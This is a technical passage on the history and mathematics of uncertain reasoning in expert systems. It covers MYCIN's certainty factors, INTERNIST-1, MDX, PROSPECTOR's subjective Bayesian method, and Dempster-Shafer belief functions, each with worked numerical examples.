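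| 0.8 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| -0.8 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The new reading also changes the CFs in the jaundice example. Widened ducts have a likelihood ratio of 6 for gallstones and about 3.6 for pancreatic cancer, so the CF for gallstones rises from 0.50 to 0.83 and the CF for pancreatic cancer from 0.20 to 0.72.

*An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (Heckerman 2013, first published in the 1980s) extends the argument beyond MYCIN to any scheme that describes the effect of evidence with a single number. If the scheme stays within probability theory and equates independent evidence with updates that do not affect each other, that number must again be an increasing function of λ.

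### Objections to this reading

One difficulty with the likelihood-ratio reading is that MYCIN's experts never gave likelihood ratios. Heckerman reports that the builders asked them questions such as how strongly they believed in a hypothesis given the evidence, and that their answers corresponded roughly to the posterior probability. The reading therefore describes what the numbers would have to be for the arithmetic to be right, not what the experts supplied. Van der Gaag set it aside as a counterproposal for a related reason, since the aim was to check whether the original model agrees with its own definitions.

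The reading is also one of infinitely many. Richard Duda, who helped design the expert system PROSPECTOR, had noticed that (λ − 1) / (λ + 1) behaves much like a CF. Under this reading, CFs X and Y of any sign combine to (X + Y) / (1 + XY). Two CFs of 0.5 give 0.80 under this formula and 0.75 under MYCIN's. The results usually differ by a few hundredths, but with strong evidence on both sides MYCIN's can approach -1/2 where Duda's approaches -1/3. Heckerman saw no reason to prefer MYCIN's version. Duda's is convenient because an expert can imagine that the hypothesis starts at a probability of 1/2 and state the probability p that it would reach after the finding, which gives a CF of 2p − 1.

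Some of the required properties were Heckerman's additions. Shortliffe and Buchanan had not required equal and opposite CFs to cancel, though this followed from the revised formula, and they had stated no requirements for chaining. The properties also do not strictly require conditional independence. Heckerman's appendix shows that a different function of the probabilities would work if all the pieces of evidence for a hypothesis depended on one another in one uniform way. Heckerman considered this much less plausible than independence, and it is hard to think of a field in which it would hold.

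The probabilistic reading fits chaining least well. When a premise E is uncertain, a probability calculation requires both how much belief in the conclusion changes if E is true and how much it changes if E is false. MYCIN stored only the first number and treated the second as 0. This cannot be exactly right, because if learning that E is false leaves the probability of the conclusion unchanged, learning that E is true must also leave it unchanged, unless E has a probability of 0.

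In Heckerman's example, a person likes solo backpacking trips, which counts against being an extrovert with a CF of -0.5. Being an extrovert supports doing social work with a CF of 0.4. MYCIN draws no conclusion about social work, because the premise has a negative CF. If not being an extrovert counts against social work at -0.4, the probabilistic formula, which uses Duda's version of the CF, gives social work a CF of -0.2. In a later article, Heckerman more mildly described MYCIN's chaining formula as a close approximation to probability theory. That is fair if the premise is likely to be true, but not if it is likely to be false.

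### Why three hypotheses are too many

The derivation above assumes that the findings are independent given h and also given "not h". Idiot Bayes assumes only that they are independent given each hypothesis on the list. With two hypotheses, "not h" is the other hypothesis, so the two assumptions are the same. With three or more, "not h" is a mixture of the remaining hypotheses, and findings that are independent given each of those hypotheses may not be independent given the mixture.

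Suppose three hypotheses are equally likely and exactly one is true. Two findings each have a probability of 0.9 under the first, 0.9 under the second and 0.1 under the third, and they are independent given each hypothesis. Bayes' theorem multiplies and rescales:

| | First | Second | Third | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of both findings | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.01 | |
| True posterior | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.006 | 1 |
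| Posterior by the CF route | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.006 | 1.24 |

In the certainty factor (CF) calculation, the probability of a finding if the first hypothesis is false is the average of 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.5. So λ = 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and the CF is 0.44. Two such CFs combine to 0.69, which corresponds to a λ of 3.24. The prior odds are 0.5, so the posterior odds are 1.62 and the probability is 0.62. The second hypothesis likewise gets 0.62, so the probabilities of two hypotheses that cannot both be true add up to more than 1.

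The error comes from using a λ of 1.8 for both findings. As in the jaundice example, the first finding changes the mix of rivals, so the second finding's λ is only about 1.1. More evidence makes the error worse. After ten such findings, the CF calculation gives each of the first two hypotheses a probability of 0.994, although the true value is still 0.50.

The mixture also makes λ vary between clinics. In the jaundice example, the λ of widened ducts for gallstones is 6 if 40% of patients have hepatitis and 10% have pancreatic cancer. Where these figures are reversed, 45% of the patients without gallstones have widened ducts. λ then falls to 2 and the CF from 0.83 to 0.5, although gallstones still widen the ducts in 90% of cases. Heckerman considers this a practical defect of rules that run from symptom to disease. Physicians find it easier to judge how often a disease produces a symptom,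 and that figure does not change with the local mix of diseases.

### The impossibility results

In 1981 Pednault, Zucker and Muresan made the problem look worse than it was. They considered three or more hypotheses of which exactly one is true, and concluded that if the evidence is independent given each hypothesis and given its negation, no evidence can change any probability. Glymour disproved this in 1985 with a counterexample that has three hypotheses and two findings. One finding proves the first hypothesis, and the other is equally likely under all three.

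Glymour left open whether the claim would hold if no finding could rule a hypothesis out. Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, showed that it would not, but that most of it survives. Under these assumptions, at most one finding can change the probability of any given hypothesis. Johnson's proof takes two findings and writes down the equation that the two independence conditions imply for each hypothesis. Adding up the equations for all n hypotheses gives

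(n − 2) × P(e₁) × P(e₂) = (n − 2) × P(e₁ and e₂)

With two hypotheses both sides are 0 and nothing follows. With three or more, dividing by n − 2 shows that the findings must also be independent in the whole population, so all three of the conditions that van der Gaag found incompatible now hold. The equation for a single hypothesis then reduces to

[P(e₁) − P(e₁ | h)] × [P(e₂) − P(e₂ | h)] = 0

One of the brackets must be 0, so one of the findings is equally likely whether or not h is true and does not change the probability of h.

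Johnson's example has four equally likely hypotheses. The first finding has probabilities of 1/3, 2/3, 1/2 and 1/2 under them, and the second has 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3. The first finding changes the probabilities of only the first two hypotheses, and the second changes those of only the other two. A diagnostic program would be of little use if no disease could have more than one relevant symptom.

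Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had already answered Pednault and colleagues in 1982. *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* keeps the assumption that findings are independent given each hypothesis, but drops the assumption that they are independent given its negation. Each finding then has a list of probabilities, one under each hypothesis, and the program multiplies the lists term by term and rescales the result to add up to 1. In the example above, this calculation gives 0.497, 0.497 and 0.006. It needs three numbers for each finding, as many as certainty factors, which need a separate rule for each hypothesis. It also needs a set of priors, which MYCIN's builders had wanted to avoid.

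Johnson agreed that independence given each hypothesis is often a reasonable approximation, but gave a physical reason why independence given the negation is not. Suppose two thermometers with small, separate errors measure a patient's temperature. If the true temperature is exactly 38.0 degrees, the readings vary only because of these errors, so one reading does not help predict the other. If one knows only that the temperature is not 38.0 degrees, a reading of 40.1 on one thermometer makes a reading near 40.1 on the other very likely.

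### Detachment and locality

Rules were attractive because a builder could add or remove one without touching the others. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz 2013, first published in the 1980s) distinguishes being able to add a rule without rewriting the others from being able to add one without making their numbers wrong. A builder can certainly add a rule to a program with certainty factors without rewriting the rest, and the program will still run, but the numbers on the old rules may no longer be right.

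If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, however someone found out that they are parallel and whatever else is true. Pearl called the first of these properties of logical rules detachment, and the second is called locality. The CF model assumes that uncertain rules also have both properties, but they often do not.

Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, show how locality fails with three jars of jelly beans. One holds a white bean and a black one, another two white beans, and the third two black ones. Someone picks a jar at random, draws a bean, puts it back and draws again. A black bean on the first draw is no evidence for or against the mixed jar, because it has a probability of 1/2 either way. The rule that infers the mixed jar from a black bean therefore has a CF of 0. After a white bean, however, a black one proves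 that the jar is mixed, so the same rule should have a CF of 1. The builder can write separate rules for each history of draws, but must then anticipate the histories.

The standard example, from Kim and Pearl, concerns a Mr. Holmes whose neighbors telephone to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. In Heckerman's version, Dr. Watson is a practical joker, so his call supports the alarm with a certainty factor of only 0.5, while the more reliable Mrs. Gibbons's call supports it at 0.9. Together the calls support the alarm at 0.95. The alarm supports a burglary at 0.99, so the calls support a burglary at 0.94. So far the certainty-factor rules do better than Idiot Bayes, which would treat the two calls as independent evidence of a burglary even though both depend on the alarm.

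Holmes then remembers that earthquakes can trigger the alarm, and hears on the radio that there has been one. The builder adds two rules. The newscast supports an earthquake with a CF of 0.9998, and an earthquake supports the alarm with a CF of 0.95. The CF of the alarm rises to 0.997, which raises the CF of a burglary from 0.94 to 0.99. But Holmes should now be less worried about burglars, because the earthquake explains the alarm.

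Suppose a burglary and an earthquake each have a probability of 0.01 on a given night, independently of each other, and that either one always sets off the alarm and nothing else does. Under probability theory, hearing the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 0.01 to 0.50, and then learning that an earthquake occurred lowers it back to 0.01.

Detachment fails here because an increase in belief in the alarm should raise belief in a burglary if it comes from the neighbors, but not if it comes from the earthquake. Pearl explains that reasoning from an effect to its cause can safely continue to that cause's own cause, but when belief in an effect rises because one of its causes became more likely, the increase should not be passed on to another cause.

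Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary at -0.7 does not fix this, because the rule would also apply on a night when nobody had called, when news of an earthquake has no bearing on burglary. The accurate solution is a rule for each combination of observations. Heckerman and Horvitz give a CF for burglary of 0.8 if there was a call and no announcement, 0.1 if there were both, -0.01 if there was only the announcement, and -0.05 if there was neither. Four rules are manageable, but if Holmes has to infer the earthquake from many small clues in a garbled broadcast, the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of clues. Shortliffe later joined in the criticism of his own model. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, sets out the model's limitations and recommends replacing it with the belief network, a graph of variables with conditional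 probabilities.

### One source behind three reports

The other common failure is double counting evidence. *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems* (Henrion, 1986) illustrates it with the Chernobyl nuclear accident. A listener hears on the radio that the accident may have killed several thousand people and gives the report little credence, but believes it more as television and the newspapers carry similar reports. A couple of days later, the listener learns that all the reports relied on one wire-service story, which was based on a single unconfirmed telephone interview from Moscow, and believes the claim less.

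If three reports each support a claim at 0.5, MYCIN's formula combines them into 0.875, whether the reporters worked separately or copied one another. If they copied one another, the correct value is close to 0.5. Heckerman notes that the formula can also undercount evidence when its sources are negatively correlated.

A builder who knows about the common source in advance can write rules that lead from each report to the interview, and a single rule of 0.5 that leads from the interview to the deaths, just as the neighbors' calls lead through the alarm. The total can then never exceed 0.5. This does not help if the common source comes to light only during the consultation, as it did for the listener.

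Henrion argued that most of the schemes then in use relied on fixed assumptions about dependence, which users could not see or change. Some supporters had said that a scheme without probabilities avoids such assumptions. Taking the minimum for "and", for example, assumes the greatest possible overlap. If two statements have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the probability that both are true can be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, and the minimum rule always gives 0.5. A program could report the whole range instead, but Henrion warned that after several steps the range may run from 0 to 1. No scheme that attaches one or two numbers to each statement can represent every pattern of dependence among the sources.

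## Families of hypotheses in MYCIN, INTERNIST-1 and PROSPECTOR

A certainty factor or likelihood ratio applies to one statement at a time, but much of the evidence in a specialist field bears on a family of possible answers. The expert systems MYCIN, INTERNIST (internal medicine) and PROSPECTOR (mineral exploration) dealt with this in different ways. Duda and Garvey (1980), in *A Study of Knowledge-Based Systems for Photo Interpretation*, sorted 33 programs by function and put all three under diagnosis. PROSPECTOR fits there because a geologist, like a doctor, reasons from scattered signs to a hidden cause, and in both fields the candidate causes come in families.

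### Class and Identity in MYCIN

A hypothesis in MYCIN gave one value to one attribute, so it could not be a set of organisms. To work around this limit, the builders gave each organism both a Class and an Identity. For example, the rule for Enterobacteriaceae in the short consultation drew a conclusion about Class. Other rules then passed the support for the family to individual members, such as *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*.

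Only such rules connected the two attributes. Without a rule to prevent it, MYCIN could assign a CF of 0.8 to Enterobacteriaceae as the class and 0.9 to *Pseudomonas* as the identity, although *Pseudomonas* belongs to a different family. Evidence against the family did not count against its members either. If the CF of the class was negative, the premise of each rule from class to member failed, and a member such as *E. coli* kept whatever support it had from other sources.

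The jaundice example shows what the CFs on these rules would have to be. Widened ducts raise GP, the causes outside the liver, from 0.30 to 0.88, which is a CF of 0.83 under the 1975 definition. If GP were certain, gallstones would rise from 0.20 to 0.67 and pancreatic cancer from 0.10 to 0.33, so the rules from the group to its members need CFs of 0.58 and 0.26. Multiplying each by 0.83 gives 0.49 and 0.22, close to the 0.50 and 0.20 calculated directly from the scan. Going through the group gives nearly the same result here only because the two rule CFs already take account of the priors of gallstones and cancer. MYCIN's experts had no such figures for most organisms, and its developers later called the CFs on these rules guesswork.

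CFs for a family and for its members are also hard to compare. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* points out that a CF is close to the posterior probability when the prior is small, which is a reasonable assumption for an organism's identity because there are so many candidates. A family has a larger prior because its prior is the sum of its members' priors. Suppose some evidence raises the probability of one organism from 0.02 to 0.50 and that of its family from 0.40 to 0.55. The organism's CF is 0.49 and the family's is 0.25, although the family can never be less probable than one of its members.

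Deeper hierarchies cause a further problem because MYCIN multiplied the CFs along a chain of rules. In an example from the same chapter, three rules with CFs of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 lead from a fact to a conclusion. Even if the fact is certain, the conclusion's CF is only 0.196, just below the threshold of 0.2. Jerry Wallis used this effect in a later Stanford program to decide when to abandon a line of questions. A hierarchy with four levels could lose good evidence in the same way.

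### Why the family was often enough

Physicians can often choose a drug without knowing the exact organism, because one drug may work against every likely member of a family. In the sample consultation, gentamicin covered all four organisms on MYCIN's list.

In 1979, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much MYCIN's results depended on the exact CFs of its rules. They rounded the CFs to coarser and coarser scales and reran ten meningitis cases. With steps of 0.2, the list of organisms changed in three cases and the treatment in none. With only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases but the treatment in only three. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* suggests that the treatment was stable because a single drug covers many organisms. Ten cases of one disease are a small test, and in a field where each answer requires a different action, the nine changed lists could have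 led to nine wrong decisions.

The same tolerance explains how MYCIN could work even though support for one organism did not lower belief in the others. Suppose a finding is six times as likely with gallstones as with any other cause of jaundice. Bayes' theorem raises the probability of gallstones from 0.2 to 0.6 and halves the probability of each of the other four causes, because the probabilities must add up to 1. MYCIN would raise belief in gallstones and leave the others unchanged. Lowering them would have required knowing how the remaining belief divides among them, which again depends on priors.

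When MYCIN erred, it usually kept too many organisms on its list rather than too few. This was the safer error for choosing antibiotics, though it could lead to a broader drug than the patient needed. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that there would have been reason to doubt the CF model if MYCIN had needed a single best diagnosis.

### Scoring findings in INTERNIST-1

INTERNIST-1 did need to name the disease. Jack Myers, a specialist in internal medicine, developed it at the University of Pittsburgh with the computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Randolph Miller. By the early 1980s it covered about 500 diseases and 3,500 findings. Patients often had several diseases at once, so the program could not use a frame in which exactly one answer is true.

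The physicians who built the knowledge base described each disease by a list of its findings and gave each finding on the list two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, was how strongly the finding suggests the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, was how often patients with the disease have the finding. Each finding also had an import, from 1 to 5, which did not depend on the disease and stated how badly the finding needs an explanation. INTERNIST-1 converted these numbers to points:

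| Value on the scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding present and on the disease's list (evoking strength) | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Finding on the list but absent (frequency) | | -1 | -4 | -7 | -15 | -30 |
| Finding present but not on the list (import) | | -2 | -6 | -10 | -20 | -40 |

A disease also earned a bonus if the program had already concluded that the patient had a related disease.

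Suppose a patient has jaundice, widened bile ducts, weight loss and a painful knee, but no attacks of severe abdominal pain. With invented but plausible weights, three of the candidates score as follows:

| | Gallstones | Pancreatic cancer | Hepatitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Widened ducts | 20 | 10 | -20 |
| Weight loss | -10 | 10 | 4 |
| Painful knee | -6 | -6 | -6 |
| No severe abdominal pain | -15 | -7 | 0 |
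| Total | -1 | 17 | -2 |

None of the three diseases explains the knee finding, so it lowers their scores equally and does not affect their order. Widened ducts correctly separate the two causes outside the liver from hepatitis. This requires no hypothesis for the group, because each disease has its own entry for widened ducts.

Adding points in INTERNIST-1 resembles adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios, but an evoking strength is not a likelihood ratio. An evoking strength of 3 means that the disease is the most common cause of the finding, and this depends partly on how common the disease is. The total therefore counts the disease's prevalence once for every finding it explains, whereas Bayes' theorem counts it only once, in the prior.

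### Partitioning diseases into competitors

INTERNIST-1 separated rival explanations from diseases that the patient might have at the same time, which a ranking of all 500 diseases by score would mix together. In its rule, two diseases compete if one of them explains every finding that the other explains. In the example, pancreatic cancer explains the jaundice, the ducts and the weight loss. Gallstones explain only the first two, and hepatitis explains the jaundice and the weight loss, so both compete with cancer. Arthritis explains only the knee, so it does not compete with cancer, and the program sets it aside as a possible second problem.

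INTERNIST-1 compared the highest-scoring disease only with its competitors. It asked for more findings until that disease was at least 90 points ahead, which is more than a single finding could add to a score. It then accepted the disease, removed the findings that the disease explained, and repeated the process with the rest.

INTERNIST-1 thus built a small frame for each patient instead of using a fixed one, which let it diagnose several diseases in turn. But a single finding could change the frame abruptly. Suppose the patient also has a fever, which is on the list for gallstones but not for cancer. Each disease now explains something the other does not, so the program no longer treats them as competitors. It could then accept cancer without ever comparing it with gallstones, although both still explain the widened ducts and the patient probably has only one of them.

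The Pittsburgh group also arranged its diseases in a hierarchy, from organ systems down through categories to individual diseases. In the design Pople described in the 1970s, each category had the findings that all its members shared. The program could consider a category as a whole until a finding distinguished between its members, and then replace the category with them. A finding typical of most but not all members could not be attached to the category. A strict hierarchy also has only one place for each disease, but a liver infection belongs with both infections and liver diseases. Pople later worked on a successor, CADUCEUS, that was to add links between causes and effects.

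### MDX and the jaundice tree

MDX, which B. Chandrasekaran and colleagues built at Ohio State University around 1980 to diagnose liver disease, relied on its hierarchy much more directly. Its knowledge of jaundice formed a tree much like the one in the jaundice example, with causes inside and outside the liver on separate branches. Each node had its own small set of rules for judging whether the patient's findings fitted it. MDX started at the top. If the findings supported a node, it went on to the nodes below, and if they ruled the node out, it dropped the entire branch.

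MDX attached evidence about a group of hypotheses to the node for that group. The rules about widened ducts sat at the node for causes outside the liver, so the rules at the nodes for gallstones and cancer only had to distinguish those two. MDX rated each node on a short scale from ruled out to confirmed, and the rules for combining evidence could differ from node to node. The experts who wrote those rules could therefore allow for overlapping findings, which a universal formula like MYCIN's could not.

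The weakness of searching strictly from the top is that the program must evaluate a group before its members. Suppose the ducts look normal, as they sometimes do early on, but an X-ray clearly shows a stone in the bile duct. If the program rejects the branch because of the ducts, it never reaches the node where the stone counts as evidence. The builders can add a rule about stones at the higher node, but they have to anticipate every finding that is specific to one member and strong enough to keep the group from being rejected.

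### Two likelihood ratios per rule

PROSPECTOR stayed closer to probability theory. SRI International, a research institute in California, built it to help geologists in the early stages of investigating a possible drilling site. According to SRI's description of the paper *PROSPECTOR*, the program predicted a previously unknown molybdenum deposit in Washington State.

The method comes from Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976), in *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*. They wanted to keep the mathematics of Bayes' theorem while drawing the numbers from an expert's judgment, because adequate statistics did not exist. Each hypothesis has a prior, and each rule from evidence E to hypothesis H has two likelihood ratios. The first is the usual λ, for when E is present, and the second is for when E is absent:

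λ′ = P(not E | H) / P(not E | not H)

If E is present, the program multiplies the odds on H by λ, and if E is absent, by λ′. For widened ducts and gallstones, λ is 6, as before, and λ′ = (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.15) = 0.12. A scan that shows normal ducts therefore lowers the probability of gallstones from 0.20 to 0.03. A MYCIN rule covers only the presence of the evidence, so normal ducts would require a second rule.

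Some of the Stanford group preferred a single number per rule because the alternative meant asking experts for two or more. The extra numbers matter when a program combines many weak rules. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* remarks that PROSPECTOR avoids MYCIN's rapid convergence to 1 because likelihood ratios have no upper limit, but this is only part of the reason. Ten MYCIN rules of 0.1 combine to 0.65, and the matching likelihood ratios of 1.11 multiply to 2.9, which is the same strength of evidence in Heckerman's reading. But PROSPECTOR applies the 2.9 to a prior, so a hypothesis that starts at 0.05 reaches only 0.13, whereas a CF of 0.65 is well above MYCIN's threshold.

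PROSPECTOR still compared each hypothesis with its negation, so it had the same difficulty as certainty factors when there were several rivals.

### Uncertain evidence

Often the user is unsure whether E is present. Suppose a blurred scan gives widened ducts a probability of p. If the blurred scan matters to the diagnosis only through what it shows about the ducts, probability theory gives a weighted average:

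P(H | scan) = p × P(H | E) + (1 − p) × P(H | not E)

This is a straight line from 0.03 at p = 0 to 0.60 at p = 1. If p equals the prior probability of widened ducts, the scan has added no information, so the line should give the prior probability of gallstones, 0.20. For that to happen, the prior of widened ducts must be 0.30. But experts estimate these numbers separately, and the estimates are rarely consistent. If the expert puts the prior of widened ducts at 0.40, a scan that adds no information raises the probability of gallstones from 0.20 to 0.26. Such errors can build up in a long chain of rules.

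Duda and colleagues dealt with the inconsistency by bending the line. Instead of correcting the expert, the program draws one straight segment from p = 0 to the point where both E and H are at their priors, and another from there to p = 1:

- If p is at or below the prior of E: P(H | scan) = P(H | not E) + (P(H) − P(H | not E)) × p / P(E)
- If p is above it: P(H | scan) = P(H) + (P(H | E) − P(H)) × (p − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

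PROSPECTOR's users answered on a scale from -5 (certainly absent) to 5 (certainly present), where 0 meant that they did not know. The program placed each answer proportionally between the prior of E and 0 or 1. With a prior of 0.40 for widened ducts, the two methods compare as follows:

| User's answer | Probability of widened ducts | Gallstones, straight line | Gallstones, bent line |
|---|---|---|---|
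| -5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| -2 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An answer of 3 moves the probability of gallstones three fifths of the way from 0.20 to 0.60, to 0.44, whatever the expert's prior for widened ducts. The program then converts this result into an effective likelihood ratio so that it can be combined with other rules. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.79, which gives a ratio of 3.1. If a second, independent rule has a λ of 2, the odds become 1.57 and the probability 0.61.

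The bent line also lets the program use rules in which the presence of E supports H but the absence of E has no effect on it. MYCIN's rules imply this combination, although it is inconsistent in probability theory. The lower segment then becomes flat, and the probability of H stays at its prior value whenever E is less likely than expected.

The repair lets the program work with inconsistent numbers, but it does not make the answers correct. Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I*, which first appeared in the 1980s, compared PROSPECTOR's results on a large number of artificial rule networks with those of probability theory and a related method, minimum cross-entropy. PROSPECTOR was generally accurate on the restricted set of problems that fit its assumptions, but even there it did worse under some conditions.

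### Special cases

PROSPECTOR's rules covered minerals and rocks at different levels of detail. One rule might refer to sulfide minerals and another to pyrite, which is a sulfide. Duda, Hart and colleagues (1977), in *Semantic Network Representation In Rule Based Inference System*, describe how the program stored premises and conclusions as a network of linked concepts instead of plain text. The network could record that one concept is a subset of another, so the program could recognize that a statement about pyrite is a special case of a statement about sulfides.

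Under the laws of probability, a special case can never be more probable than the general one. Pyrite is a sulfide, so if a geologist reports pyrite with a probability of 0.9, the probability of sulfides cannot be 0.5. PROSPECTOR used its subset links to keep related statements within this limit. MYCIN, which had separate attributes for class and identity, could not do this.

A limit does not determine the exact probability, however. In the jaundice example, if gallstones have a probability of 0.60, the causes outside the liver must have a probability of at least 0.60. The correct figure is 0.88, because pancreatic cancer contributes another 0.28. Conversely, if the group has a probability of 0.88, the probability of gallstones could be anywhere between 0 and 0.88. In a network of concepts, a program can let pyrite inherit whatever is true of all sulfides, but it cannot copy a probability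 down the hierarchy in the same way.

### What a general method would need

Each of these systems solved part of the problem. A general method would have to accept evidence about any set in the hierarchy, from all the causes outside the liver to gallstones alone, without making the expert divide support for a group among its members. Support for gallstones should count in full toward the group that contains them, and it should lower belief in rival causes by an amount the method determines without extra rules. The method would also have to handle evidence against a single cause, which supports a set that is not in the tree.

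The method would also have to remain practical as the number of candidates grows. Twenty organisms have more than a million subsets, and storing a number for each would be as unmanageable as storing every combination of findings. Gordon and Shortliffe worked on both requirements in the mid-1980s, starting from a theory of evidence in which belief can be assigned to a set without being divided among its members.

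## Belief functions and Dempster's rule of combination

The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics of this theory at Harvard in the 1960s while generalizing R. A. Fisher's method for getting probabilities for an unknown quantity from observations without a prior, which most statisticians distrusted. Dempster's version gave each statement a lower and an upper probability, and included a rule for combining the results of independent observations.

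Glenn Shafer took Dempster's course as a graduate student in 1971. Shafer (2016) recalls in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* that he found the laws of probability convincing for frequencies but not for degrees of belief, and wondered why Dempster's calculus could not handle everyday, non-statistical evidence. His 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, began as an article about a conjecture. Few readers ever noticed the conjecture, and readers used the introductory chapters instead. In the *Foreword* to a later collection of papers, Shafer called his most influential contributions simplifications of Dempster's theory.

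Shafer spent the academic year 1978–79 at Stanford, where the psychologist Amos Tversky asked him whether his rules described how people reason or prescribed how they should. Shafer said they did neither, much as the MYCIN group had told Suppes. By then, Shafer's book was circulating among Stanford's artificial intelligence researchers. John Lowrance, a doctoral student in Massachusetts, got a copy that had belonged to Richard Duda of PROSPECTOR, and gave talks about the theory at Californian laboratories in 1980.

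Three papers followed at a conference in Vancouver in 1981. Barnett (1981), in *Computational Methods for A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, gave the Dempster-Shafer theory its name. Garvey, Lowrance and Fischler (1981), in *An Inference Technique for Integrating Knowledge from Disparate Sources*, applied it to machine perception. Leonard Friedman of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory suggested using it in MYCIN and PROSPECTOR. At Stanford, Jean Gordon, a mathematician who had come to study medicine, did most of the work of relating it to MYCIN. The group never put the theory into the program, so Gordon and Shortliffe's case for it rests on worked calculations.

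### Mass, belief and plausibility

A mass assignment, m, gives every subset of the frame Θ a number from 0 to 1. The empty set gets 0, and the numbers add up to 1. The mass m(A) is the share of belief that the evidence commits to A and to nothing more specific. An ordinary probability distribution is the special case in which all the mass lies on singletons.

Denœux (2026), in *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering*, gives the example of a car with a sensor that classifies each object on the road as a pedestrian, a vehicle or something else. The sensor reports "pedestrian or vehicle", and there is a 10% chance that it is faulty. The set {pedestrian, vehicle} gets a mass of 0.9, because the object is one of those two if the sensor works. Θ gets the other 0.1, because the report carries no information if the sensor is faulty.

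Two further quantities follow from the masses:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all subsets B of A

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that have a member in common with A

Bel(A) is the belief in A and Pl(A) is its plausibility. Barnett suggests thinking of each mass as free to move around inside its set but unable to leave it. Belief is then the mass that has to stay inside A, and plausibility is the mass that could end up there. For the sensor:

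| Set | Mass | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| {pedestrian} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {vehicle} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {pedestrian, vehicle} | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| {something else} | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Θ | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The belief interval of a set runs from its belief to its plausibility, and its width is the amount of belief that the evidence commits to neither the set nor its negation. For an ordinary probability distribution, the width is always 0.

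This can directly represent the judgment of the expert who accepted 0.7 for streptococcus but refused 0.3 for the alternatives. The findings put a mass of 0.7 on {streptococcus} and leave 0.3 on Θ, so belief in "not streptococcus" is 0 and the interval for streptococcus is 0.7 to 1.

### Ignorance and equal shares

With no evidence, the whole mass of 1 stays on Θ, an assignment called vacuous. Every set other than Θ and the empty set then has belief 0 and plausibility 1.

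Equal probabilities, by contrast, depend on how someone lists the possible answers. One version of Gordon and Shortliffe's jaundice example has four causes, two of them inside the liver. At 0.25 each, those two have a total probability of 0.5. Adding oral contraceptives, a third cause inside the liver, lowers each cause to 0.2 and raises the probability of a cause inside the liver to 0.6, although nobody has learned anything about the patient.

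*Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) repeats Shafer's example of whether there is life around the star Sirius. Dividing probability equally between "life" and "no life" gives life a probability of 1/2. If "no life" is split into "planets but no life" and "no planets", dividing probability equally among the three answers lowers the probability of life to 1/3. The vacuous assignment gives life an interval of 0 to 1 in both cases.

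This is an argument against dividing probability equally. It is a weaker argument against probability itself, because someone who has settled on 1/2 for "no life" can divide that half between the two new answers and leave life at 1/2. The difficulty is justifying the first 1/2. Barnett thought that someone who has the information Bayesian statistics requires should use Bayesian statistics, because no other method works as well, and that the new theory is for cases in which the information is incomplete.

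### The rule

Dempster's rule combines two mass assignments on the same frame, m₁ and m₂. It multiplies each mass in the first by each mass in the second and gives the product to the intersection of the two sets. Some pairs of sets may have no member in common. The products of those pairs add up to the conflict, κ, and since the empty set cannot hold any mass, the rule drops them and rescales the rest:

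κ = the sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs X, Y with no common member

m(A) = (the sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs X, Y whose intersection is A) / (1 − κ)

Unreliable sources make sense of both steps. Suppose one test indicates hepatitis and works properly with a probability of 0.8, and another test indicates that the patient does not have hepatitis and works properly with a probability of 0.7. If the tests fail independently, there are four cases:

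| First test | Second test | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | 0.56 | impossible, since the results contradict each other |
| works | fails | 0.24 | hepatitis |
| fails | works | 0.14 | not hepatitis |
| fails | fails | 0.06 | nothing |

At least one of the tests must have failed, so only the last three cases remain. Their probabilities add up to 0.44, and dividing each by 0.44 gives 0.545 for hepatitis, 0.318 against it and 0.136 uncommitted. This rescaling is ordinary conditioning on the cases that are still possible. It also removes the information about how badly the sources disagreed, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticized.

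In his 1976 book, Shafer admitted that he had "no conclusive a priori argument" for Dempster's rule, only that it seemed to reflect how people pool evidence. He later supplied a scale for judging evidence by comparing it with a witness who is reliable with a known probability, or with a message in a randomly chosen code. The rule requires the two bodies of evidence to be distinct, with unrelated uncertainties.

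The order of combination does not matter, and combining with the vacuous assignment changes nothing. If κ is 1, the two bodies of evidence contradict each other completely and the rule gives no result.

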